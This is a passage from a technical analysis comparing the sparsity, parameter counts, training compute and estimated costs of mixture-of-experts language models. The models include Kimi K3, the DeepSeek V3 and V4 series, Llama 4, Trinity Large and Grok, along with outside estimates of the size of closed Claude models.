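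A fixed-size summary can't reproduce every detail of a long text, so K3's other 24 layers use full attention with a compressed KV cache. They store 24 × 576 = 13,824 numbers per token, about 21 percent fewer than M4 stores in its main cache. Each conversation, however short, also needs at least 222 mebibytes for the fixed-size matrices and related data.

### How much K3 gained from sparsity and what it cost

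Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. That figure combines the effects of the new attention, changes to the connections between layers, the expert design, and better data and training methods, so it does not measure the benefit of sparsity alone. If K2's experiment is a guide, raising the expert ratio from 48 to 56 would have saved only 4 or 5 percent of the compute. Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier groups of layers instead of only on their sum. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot says this change alone raises training efficiency by about 25 percent, with less than 2 percent overhead.

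The model card and launch post give neither the number of tokens K3 was trained on nor the cost. Each pretraining token took about 6 × 104.2 billion = 625 billion FLOPs, compared with 396 billion for M4. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, the range assumed for M4, pretraining would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That would have cost $15 million to $96 million at the chip speeds and price used for M4 (540 trillion to 1,068 trillion FLOPs per second and $3 per chip-hour), or $26 million to $211 million with the slower chips and the prices assumed for K2. The cost could be lower if K3 was trained on fewer than 30 trillion tokens.

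Moonshot also used reinforcement learning. It trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agents and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model, much as MiniMax did with M4's specialists. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during K3's training and evaluation.

### K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro the first model in the K3.1 series and "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Moonshot used reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields and describes the compute for this stage as "substantially larger" than for K3, which is too vague to convert into FLOPs or dollars. Moonshot released the weights in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

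Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. Post-training normally changes the values of a model's parameters but not the layout of its layers, so K3.1 Pro very probably also has 896 routed experts per layer and 104 billion active parameters.

MiniMax compared M4's throughput with that of "Kimi K3.1", but Moonshot's announcement introduces K3.1 Pro and K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which runs two to three times as fast, and no plain K3.1. MiniMax probably meant K3.1 Pro. If a separate K3.1 exists, its size and expert count could be different.

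## DeepSeek's models, from V3 to V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V3, whose layout Moonshot adapted for K2, came out in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Each of its 58 MoE layers has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed ones. Its expert ratio is therefore 32, and its parameter ratio is about 18. V3 became famous mainly for its reported training cost of $5.6 million.

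### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage and converts them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the maximum text length to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
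| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is about 57 days of work for the whole cluster. DeepSeek notes that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes salaries. Renting the cluster for a full year at the same rate would cost about $36 million.

Post-training looks especially cheap because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The sum presumably leaves out the cost of training that model.

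The excluded experiments used a nontrivial amount of compute. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek tested each technique on smaller models before a single full training run. To check that one of these techniques, 8-bit arithmetic, did no harm, DeepSeek trained models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. If the larger model needed as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V2, which is about the same size, its 8-bit and 16-bit runs each took about 4 percent of V3's pretraining compute.

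### The dispute over the figure

Some writers have compared the $5.6 million with estimates for US models, such as the figure of about $100 million for GPT-4o in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training cost, so readers cannot check whether the two figures cover the same expenses. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that others have doubted DeepSeek's numbers altogether.

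The chip-hours are plausible. By the six-FLOP rule, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOPs per second, or 35 percent of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did not need exceptional efficiency to reach this speed, because it did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on the H800.

An outside estimate, using the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), gives a similar result of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and about 2.5 million chip-hours. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because it implies a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour instead of $2.

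Sparsity explains most of why V3 took fewer chip-hours to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on the similar H100 chip. The two models were trained on similar amounts of data, slightly more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 14.8 trillion for V3. But Llama needed 9.8 times as much computation per token, 2,448 billion FLOPs compared with V3's 250 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues.

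The figure is therefore credible as the cost of one training run, but not as the cost of developing V3. The difference matters for policy. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses V3's chip-hours to argue that better algorithms could keep improving models even if computing power stopped growing. But finding those algorithms also takes computing power, which the published figure leaves out.

DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

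### Why V3 limits each token to four machines

Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with regulations. Each machine in DeepSeek's cluster had eight chips. Links within a machine carried about 160 GB per second, while each chip's link to other machines carried 50 GB per second. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over eight machines, with 32 routed experts on each. Without countermeasures, exchanging data between machines would have taken about as long as the computation.

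When several of a token's experts are on the same machine, its vector crosses the slow network only once. The receiving chip then passes the vector over the fast internal links to the chips that hold those experts. The load on the slow network therefore depends on how many machines a token is sent to, not how many experts it uses.

V3 sends each token to at most four machines. For each machine, the router adds the two highest expert scores. It keeps the four machines with the highest sums, then picks the token's eight experts from the 128 on those machines. If the router chose experts at random with no limit, a token would visit 5.3 machines on average and eight at worst. The limit halves the worst case and cuts the average by about a quarter.

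The disadvantage is that a token can miss a high-scoring expert. Suppose two machines are candidates for fourth place. The first machine's best two experts score 0.90 and 0.20, and the second's score 0.60 and 0.55. The second machine is chosen because its total is higher (1.15 against 1.10), so the token can't use the expert that scored 0.90.

With this limit, DeepSeek could overlap nearly all communication with computation by having the chips compute one batch while they exchanged data for another. The links within each machine were 3.2 times as fast as the network between machines, so a token could use an average of 3.2 experts per machine without a slowdown. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 routed experts per token instead of eight with the same communication overhead.

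### V4-Pro has more and larger experts but uses fewer per token

DeepSeek (2026) lists a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the general release of V4-Pro on 13 August. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives V4-Pro 1.6 trillion parameters, of which a token uses 49 billion. All 61 layers are MoE layers. Each has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and a token uses six of the routed experts:

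| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 671 | 1,600 | 2,740 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 37 | 49 | 66 |
| Share of parameters used per token | 5.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Parameter ratio | 18 | 33 | 41.5 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Expert ratio | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Parameters per routed expert (millions) | 44 | 66 | 110 |
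| Always-active share of active parameters | 45% | 51% | 57% |

V4-Pro uses a larger share of its parameters per token than M4 does. At M4's ratio, it would use only about 39 billion. But DeepSeek and MiniMax both moved toward using fewer, larger experts per token. Almost all of V4-Pro's growth over V3 is in the routed experts, which went from about 654 billion parameters to 1,547 billion.

The description of V4-Pro's settings doesn't explain why DeepSeek chose 6 of 384 experts. In a passage on hardware, however, the V4 report explains an advantage of wide experts. For a token's vector of length h and an expert of width w, the expert performs 6hw operations. Sending the vector at 8 bits per number and returning the result at 16 bits takes 3h bytes, so

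operations per byte sent = 6hw / 3h = 2w

V4-Pro's experts are 3,072 numbers wide, which gives 6,144 operations per byte communicated. A chip that performs 1 quadrillion operations per second could hide the communication with a link of about 163 GB per second. It would need 244 GB per second with V3's narrower experts, and 98 GB per second with M4's if they are 5,120 wide. This fits the idea that MiniMax chose large experts to reduce the bandwidth needed between chips.

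Using fewer experts per token also raises the maximum speed for each user. Zhao and colleagues considered an idealized system in which each chip holds one expert, handles 32 tokens at a time and has a 50-GB-per-second link. If communication were the only limit, V3 could generate 67 tokens per second for each user. The same calculation gives about 87 for V4-Pro and 116 for M4. Links of 900 GB per second would raise V3's limit to about 1,200, so the number of experts per token matters most on slower networks.

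### How DeepSeek changed the routing

V4-Pro does not limit how many machines each token can be sent to. DeepSeek redesigned how it spreads the work after finding that communication in a V4 layer takes less time than computation. The new software divides the experts into groups called waves. While the chips compute one wave, they send vectors to the next and return results from the previous one. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines, and up to 1.96 times as fast for small batches, such as when generating text during reinforcement learning.

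DeepSeek also replaced V3's sigmoid scores with

s = √(ln(1 + exp(z)))

where z is the raw score. Sigmoid scores can't exceed 1, so they barely distinguish between experts with high raw scores, while the new function keeps rising. For two selected experts with raw scores of 5 and 3, sigmoid gives normalized weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The new function gives 0.56 and 0.44.

In the first three layers, a fixed rule called hash routing sends each token, or word fragment, to the same experts every time, whatever the surrounding text. For the other layers, DeepSeek kept the bias method of load balancing and a weak auxiliary loss. V3 had dense networks in its first three layers, and M4 has them in its first four.

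### Unstable training and its remedies

DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable loss spikes in V3's training and never had to return to an earlier saved version. V4 was harder to train. Its loss sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the MoE layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier version helped only temporarily.

One remedy, Anticipatory Routing, breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the model. The model processes each batch with its current parameters but selects the experts using slightly older ones. This adds about 20 percent to training time while it is on, so DeepSeek activated it only after a spike and switched it off later. This kept the total overhead negligible.

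The other remedy limits values inside each expert. An expert multiplies two intermediate vectors. DeepSeek kept the numbers in one between −10 and 10, and capped those in the other at 10 before applying a nonlinear function to them. Moonshot limited values inside K3's experts for a similar reason. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works, so it is hard to predict how well they would work in a larger or sparser model.

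### V4-Pro's training compute

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. The six-FLOP rule gives these estimates for pretraining:

| Model | Tokens | FLOPs per token | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 294 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| MiniMax M4, if trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 396 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
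| MiniMax M4, high estimate | 100 trillion | 396 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |

M4 has 71 percent more total parameters than V4-Pro but needs 35 percent more compute to train on the same number of tokens. The number of tokens MiniMax used is the larger uncertainty.

V4-Pro's estimate is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, but the true total is probably above it because the rule underestimates total compute. For V3, Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOPs per token, which is already 13 percent more than the rule gives.

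DeepSeek gave V3's chip-hours in the abstract of its report and the cost in the introduction, but V4's abstract and introduction include neither figure. DeepSeek's description of V4-Pro's training setup doesn't name the chips. The tests on Huawei hardware covered only inference, so they don't show that DeepSeek trained the model on that hardware. At the chip speeds and price assumed for M4, V4-Pro's pretraining would have cost about $8 million to $15 million, compared with $10 million to $20 million for M4 on the same 33 trillion tokens.

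### What the smaller V4 models add

DeepSeek trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, on nearly the same amount of data, 32 trillion tokens. It has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and V4-Flash scored 30.1. The gap was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of academic knowledge and reasoning, where V4-Pro scored 73.5 and V4-Flash scored 68.3. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size. It also found that the finished V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason for longer. V4-Pro has more total parameters and more active parameters than V4-Flash, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

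DeepSeek changed the architecture again with V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, a set of tables in which the model looks up a few entries at a time. DeepSeek had said in the V4 report that it would explore this kind of sparsity, which adds stored parameters with little extra computation.

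V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token when it generates text but only 8 billion when it reads a prompt. It has 40 layers, and the upper 20 compute the keys and values for their long-range attention from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. The model therefore has two ratios of total parameters to parameters used per token, 34.5 for generating and 69 for reading, not counting Engram.

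The model also processes images, and DeepSeek gave each expert separate balancing biases for text and image tokens. Otherwise, an expert that received too many image tokens and too few text tokens could appear balanced. M4 faces the same problem because its experts also process both kinds of token.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model roughly matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding before post-training, and does 5 to 10 percent better on held-out tests. Pretraining it on 45 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than half the compute used for V4-Pro. DeepSeek credits both better data and the more efficient design. A model with a third of V4-Pro's parameters could therefore catch up with it within months. But after post-training, V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

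## US models: published designs and undisclosed ones

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so outsiders can check how many experts each layer has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest US models, do not routinely publish even a parameter count for them. Google has said that its Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixtures of experts, but not how large they are. Firm figures for US designs come mostly from models with published weights, which are much smaller than M4, and from a few statements by executives, while all other figures are outside estimates.

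### Published US designs

The table uses the developers' own figures, with Nemotron's taken from Nvidia's announcement in December 2025:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Parameter ratio | Routed experts used per token | Expert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI, 2024) | 314 | About 79 | 4 | 2 of 8 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, 2025) | 400 | 17 | 23.5 | 1 of 128 | 128 |
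| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, unreleased) | Nearly 2,000 | 288 | About 7 | 1 of 16 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 117 | 5.1 | 23 | 4 of 128 | 32 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, 2026) | 400 | 13 | 31 | 4 of 256 | 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, 2026) | About 500 | Up to 50 | About 10 | – | – |
| MiniMax M4 | 2,740 | 66 | 41.5 | 4 of 384 | 96 |

Meta said Behemoth had 16 experts. The table assumes that each token would have used one of them, as in the smaller Llama 4 models.

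Behemoth is the only US model in the table that comes near M4's total size. It was still in training when Meta announced it in April 2025, and Meta used it as a teacher for the smaller models. Meta said that training ran on 32,000 chips at 390 trillion FLOPs per second each, and that the Llama 4 data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was to see 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining needed

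6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

or about 37 million chip-hours. That is 48 days for the whole cluster and $74 million to $111 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. M4 needs less than a quarter as much compute for the same amount of data.

Meta never released Behemoth. According to press reports in May 2025, the company delayed it because engineers doubted that it improved enough on earlier models. SemiAnalysis later blamed several technical decisions, including Expert Choice routing, in which experts select tokens. This method works better in training, where thousands of tokens from a text are available at once, than in generation. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

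Maverick, which Meta did release, has a higher expert ratio than M4. Its parameter ratio is much lower because only every second layer is an MoE layer, and each token uses only one routed expert in those layers. About 14 billion of its 17 billion active parameters are therefore the same for every token. Meta reported 2.38 million chip-hours for training Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, which would cost $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, or $4.2 million at the same price.

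The US design most like M4's is Trinity Large, which the startup Arcee released in January 2026. Like M4, it sends each token to four routed experts and one shared expert. Arcee found it hard to keep the routing stable at this level of sparsity and increased the number of dense layers at the start of the model from three to six. Pretraining on 17 trillion tokens took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.9 million at $3 per hour. Arcee put the cost of the whole effort, including salaries, data and several smaller models, at about $20 million, roughly four times as much.

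Nemotron 3 Ultra has more parameters than Trinity Large but is much less sparse. Its routed experts work on shortened vectors. Nvidia calls this design LatentMoE, and Kimi K3 uses a modified form of it.

A comparison by Magic, another US developer, gives a rough estimate of Nemotron's training compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) tested how well several open models predict private code, then calculated how much less compute Magic's own training method would need to match each one. It would need 48 times less for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 47 times less for Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose scores were almost identical. This implies that Nemotron's pretraining took slightly less compute than V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Magic's tests on research papers and math problems point to about 6 × 10²⁴. With 50 billion active parameters, a range of 6 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs corresponds to 20 trillion to 30 trillion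 tokens.

Neither Trinity Large nor Nemotron 3 Ultra reaches a trillion parameters, and M4 is more than five times as large as either.

### What Elon Musk has said about Grok

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has not published the weights of its latest Grok models, but Elon Musk has repeatedly given their total size:

| Date | Model | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion |
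| 14 November 2025 | Grok 5, then planned for early 2026 | 6 trillion |
| 8 April 2026 | Two of seven models in training | 6 trillion and 10 trillion |
| Late May 2026 | v8-small, then in use on X | 0.5 trillion |
| 28 June 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion |

The figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4 follows from Musk's remark to investors that Grok 5 would be twice their size, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The figures for v8-small and Grok 4.5 come from IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 5 had not been released by early December 2026, and Musk had not said whether it would be the 6-trillion-parameter model or the 10-trillion-parameter one, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

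Grok 4.5 has half as many parameters as Musk gave for Grok 4, though SpaceXAI called it the company's smartest model when it came out in July. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported, and was testing Grok 4.8 in early December. The statements on size cover neither Grok 4.6 nor Grok 4.8.

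They also leave out active parameters and the number of experts, so they don't show Grok's sparsity or training compute. Grok 4.5 would use 36 billion parameters per token if its ratio of total to active parameters matched M4's, but 188 billion if the ratio were 8.

Grok 4.5's price does not reveal how many active parameters it has. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $0.80 and $3.10 for M4. Its input price is 2.5 times M4's, although M4 has 1.8 times as many total parameters. The difference could come from more active parameters, a higher profit margin or both.

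### Anthropic's statement on training compute

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief architect of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities.

The same figure appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article that Anthropic's chief science officer published that day, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and links to a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning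 and other post-training.

The word "most" allows for large exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic has three unreleased ones from August, September and November. The last two scored higher than any released Claude model on the company's own capability index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

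It is also unclear how Anthropic counts compute that several models share. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute used to train Mythos 5 contributed to Opus 4.8 but may not be included in its total. 机器之心 says the limit applies to a single training run. It also reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

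Anthropic had made a similar statement in early 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that future models would be much bigger. At $2 per hour, $30 million would have bought 15 million hours on H100 chips, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs at 40 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

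Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid improvements in algorithms. He believes a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in any one training run. Magic's results support the idea that better algorithms can save a great deal of compute. The company says its model predicted text as well as V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. But that comparison was made before post-training and doesn't show that a finished model would perform equally well.

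Training M4 took an estimated 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, including reinforcement learning. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore used at most two to seven times as much training compute as M4, and some may have used less. Anthropic has argued since June that the legal threshold for large developers should fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would put M4 above it.

The statement sets a limit on a model's active parameters only if we know how much data it was trained on. With 10²⁶ FLOPs, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could have at most 556 billion active parameters, and one trained on 100 trillion tokens could have at most 167 billion.

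### How Nesov estimates the size of Opus

Before the statement, Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4.x models use about 650 billion parameters per token. The estimate starts from a guess that Anthropic pretrained the original Opus 4 on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. Running for three months at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Nesov then assumed that Anthropic split this compute between model size and data in the way that gives the best predictions. Meta's work on Llama 3 suggests about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model. Experiments with MoE models suggest three times as many tokens per active parameter when the parameter ratio is 8, or 120. If N is the number of active parameters, then

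6 × N × 120N = 3 × 10²⁶

which gives N ≈ 645 billion.

Nesov estimated the total size from hardware memory, assuming that Anthropic designed the model to run on Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, a system of 64 linked chips with 6 terabytes of HBM. If half of that memory holds weights at 8 bits per parameter, the model can have 3 trillion parameters. The parameter ratio is then about 4.6, lower than the ratio of 8 used for the figure of 120 tokens.

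Prices enter the calculation as a check. Reading a million input tokens takes

2 × 650 billion × 1 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

A Trainium 2 chip running at 60 percent of its peak speed needs 0.46 hours for this. At $1.23 per chip-hour, this costs $0.57, while Anthropic charges $5 for the same tokens with Opus 4.8. Output tokens cost much more because the chips must read the weights and each conversation's KV cache at every step. Nesov estimates that they cost $9 per million, compared with a price of $25.

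The profit margin depends on the mix of tokens. If 2 percent of tokens are output and 90 percent of the input comes from a cache, a million tokens bring in $1.43 on average and cost $0.24, a margin of about 84 percent. This assumes that cached input is billed at a tenth of the normal price and costs Anthropic nothing. SemiAnalysis had put Anthropic's margin on Opus 4.8 above 80 percent. A Latent Space headline about Anthropic's stock market filing, *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*, gives 85 percent, apparently for the whole company.

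### How the new statement changed the estimate

McCandlish's statement suggested to Nesov that Opus 4.x had used about a quarter of the compute in the original estimate. Because N is squared in the equation above, a quarter of the compute means half as many active parameters, or about 325 billion. But a model that small would cost too little to run to match the reported margins, unless Anthropic's chips worked much less efficiently than Nesov had assumed.

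In the reply to backslashN, Nesov therefore changed several assumptions at once. The new version has Anthropic training in 16-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, with 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 120. Chips reach about 40 percent of their peak when they serve the model, instead of 60 to 70 percent. The result is about 450 billion active parameters. The equation then gives

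6 × 450 billion × 60 × 450 billion = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

which is below Anthropic's limit.

The price check doesn't distinguish between the old and new estimates. A million input tokens cost $0.59 with 450 billion active parameters and 40 percent efficiency, and $0.57 with 650 billion and 60 percent. A model with 200 billion would cost about as much at 18 percent efficiency. Margins therefore help estimate active parameters only if one already knows how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips.

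The number of tokens per active parameter matters more. With the same 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, different ratios give very different models:

| Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Active parameters | Compared with M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27 trillion | 450 billion | 6.8 times as many |
| 120 | 38 trillion | 318 billion | 4.8 times as many |
| 500 | 78 trillion | 156 billion | 2.4 times as many |

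The last row is plausible. Moonshot trained K2 on about 475 tokens per active parameter, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is optimal for the compute budget, because it is cheaper to run afterward. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both do this in pretraining some of their models.

### Other clues to a closed model's size

Speed is another source of estimates. Reiner Pope explains the principle in a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Each pass takes at least as long as the slower of two steps, doing the arithmetic and reading the memory:

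arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × tokens in the pass / chip speed

memory time = (all weights + KV caches) / memory bandwidth

A full Trainium 2 Ultra system takes about 33 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so it can make about 30 passes per second. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, each user gets about 90 tokens per second. A model that answered much faster on this system would have to be smaller or keep shorter caches. But customers can't see which chips Anthropic is using, how many conversations share a pass or how many tokens each pass produces.

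Researchers can estimate a closed model's total parameters from its factual knowledge. They test open models of known size on obscure facts, fit a curve relating score to size, and use it to convert the closed model's score into a parameter count. One such attempt gave 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, nearly twice Nesov's figure of 3 trillion for Opus, and 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. The method assumes that models of equal size store about the same amount of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek's results contradict. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro's knowledge with a third as many parameters in its main network.

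Kaplan's article added a clue about the size of Claude models by publishing their pretraining loss, which measures how poorly they predict text. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have 0.250. Equal losses suggest that models had the same pretraining, in which case they are probably also the same size. That size can't be determined from the losses alone, because better data also lowers loss. The losses also can't be compared with those of OpenAI's models, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal notes.

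### How US models compare with M4

If Nesov's estimates are right, Opus 4.x has about as many total parameters as M4 but uses nearly seven times as many per token. Its ratio of total parameters to parameters used per token would be about 6.7 if it has 3 trillion parameters, or 8 under the assumption about training data. M4's ratio is 41.5.

The higher compute per token is plausible but not established. Even at 500 training tokens per active parameter, an Opus model trained with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would use more than twice as many parameters per token as M4. But Anthropic says that many models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and the same ratio, a model would have only about 82 billion active parameters, close to M4's 66 billion.

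API prices are weak evidence for a gap because they evidently don't rise in proportion to active parameters. Opus 4.8 costs about six times as much as M4 for input and eight times as much for output. But by Nesov's original method, the computation for a million input tokens would cost about 6 cents with M4. MiniMax charges about 14 times that, while Anthropic charges about nine times the estimated cost for Opus.

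There is even less evidence that closed US models are less sparse, because judging sparsity also requires knowing their total size. Anthropic's statement on compute does not constrain the total parameter count, and the estimate of 3 trillion rests on a guess about which hardware the model had to fit. Published US designs vary in sparsity. The ratio of total to active parameters is 7 for Behemoth and 10 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but 31 for Trinity Large, which makes it sparser than Kimi K3.

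US developers have a reason to choose less sparse models. Nesov argues that when memory limits a model's total size, using more of its parameters per token improves quality, provided the developer has enough compute. Anthropic has far more chips than MiniMax. According to 新智元, a SpaceX filing describes agreements to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 Nvidia chips. MiniMax built its reinforcement learning software for clusters of 10,000 chips.

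The gap could be wider for Anthropic's largest models. Nesov had estimated that Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters and uses 1.3 trillion per token, about 20 times as many as M4 uses. After the statement, Nesov considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Fable 5. At 60 tokens per active parameter, Fable 5 would have about 910 billion active parameters, 14 times as many as M4. These estimates are the least certain, since Anthropic's limit may not apply to either model.

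## How the models compare, and what greater sparsity buys

M4 sends each token to a smaller share of its experts than any other trillion-parameter model with a published design, but its other figures are less unusual. In the table below, (e) marks an estimate. The compute figures are also all estimates, calculated with the six-FLOP rule, and all other unmarked figures come from the developers. A dash means the developer is not known to have stated a cost in dollars.

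| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Parameter ratio | Routed experts used | Expert ratio | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | 2,740 | 66 | 41.5 | 4 of 384 | 96 | 30–100 (e) | 1.2–4.0 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2,780 | 104.2 | 27 | 16 of 896 | 56 | 30–100 (e) | 1.9–6.3 × 10²⁵ | – |
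| Llama 4 Behemoth (US, unreleased) | Nearly 2,000 | 288 | About 7 | 1 of 16 (e) | 16 (e) | 30 (e) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 6 of 384 | 64 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Ling-1T (Ant) | 1,000 | About 50 | 20 | 8 of 256 | 32 | Over 20 | At least 6.0 × 10²⁴ | – |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 744 | 40 | 19 | 8 of 256 | 32 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 8 of 256 | 32 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
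| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 400 | 17 | 23.5 | 1 of 128 | 128 | About 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Trinity Large (US) | 400 | 13 | 31 | 4 of 256 | 64 | 17 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | About $20 million |

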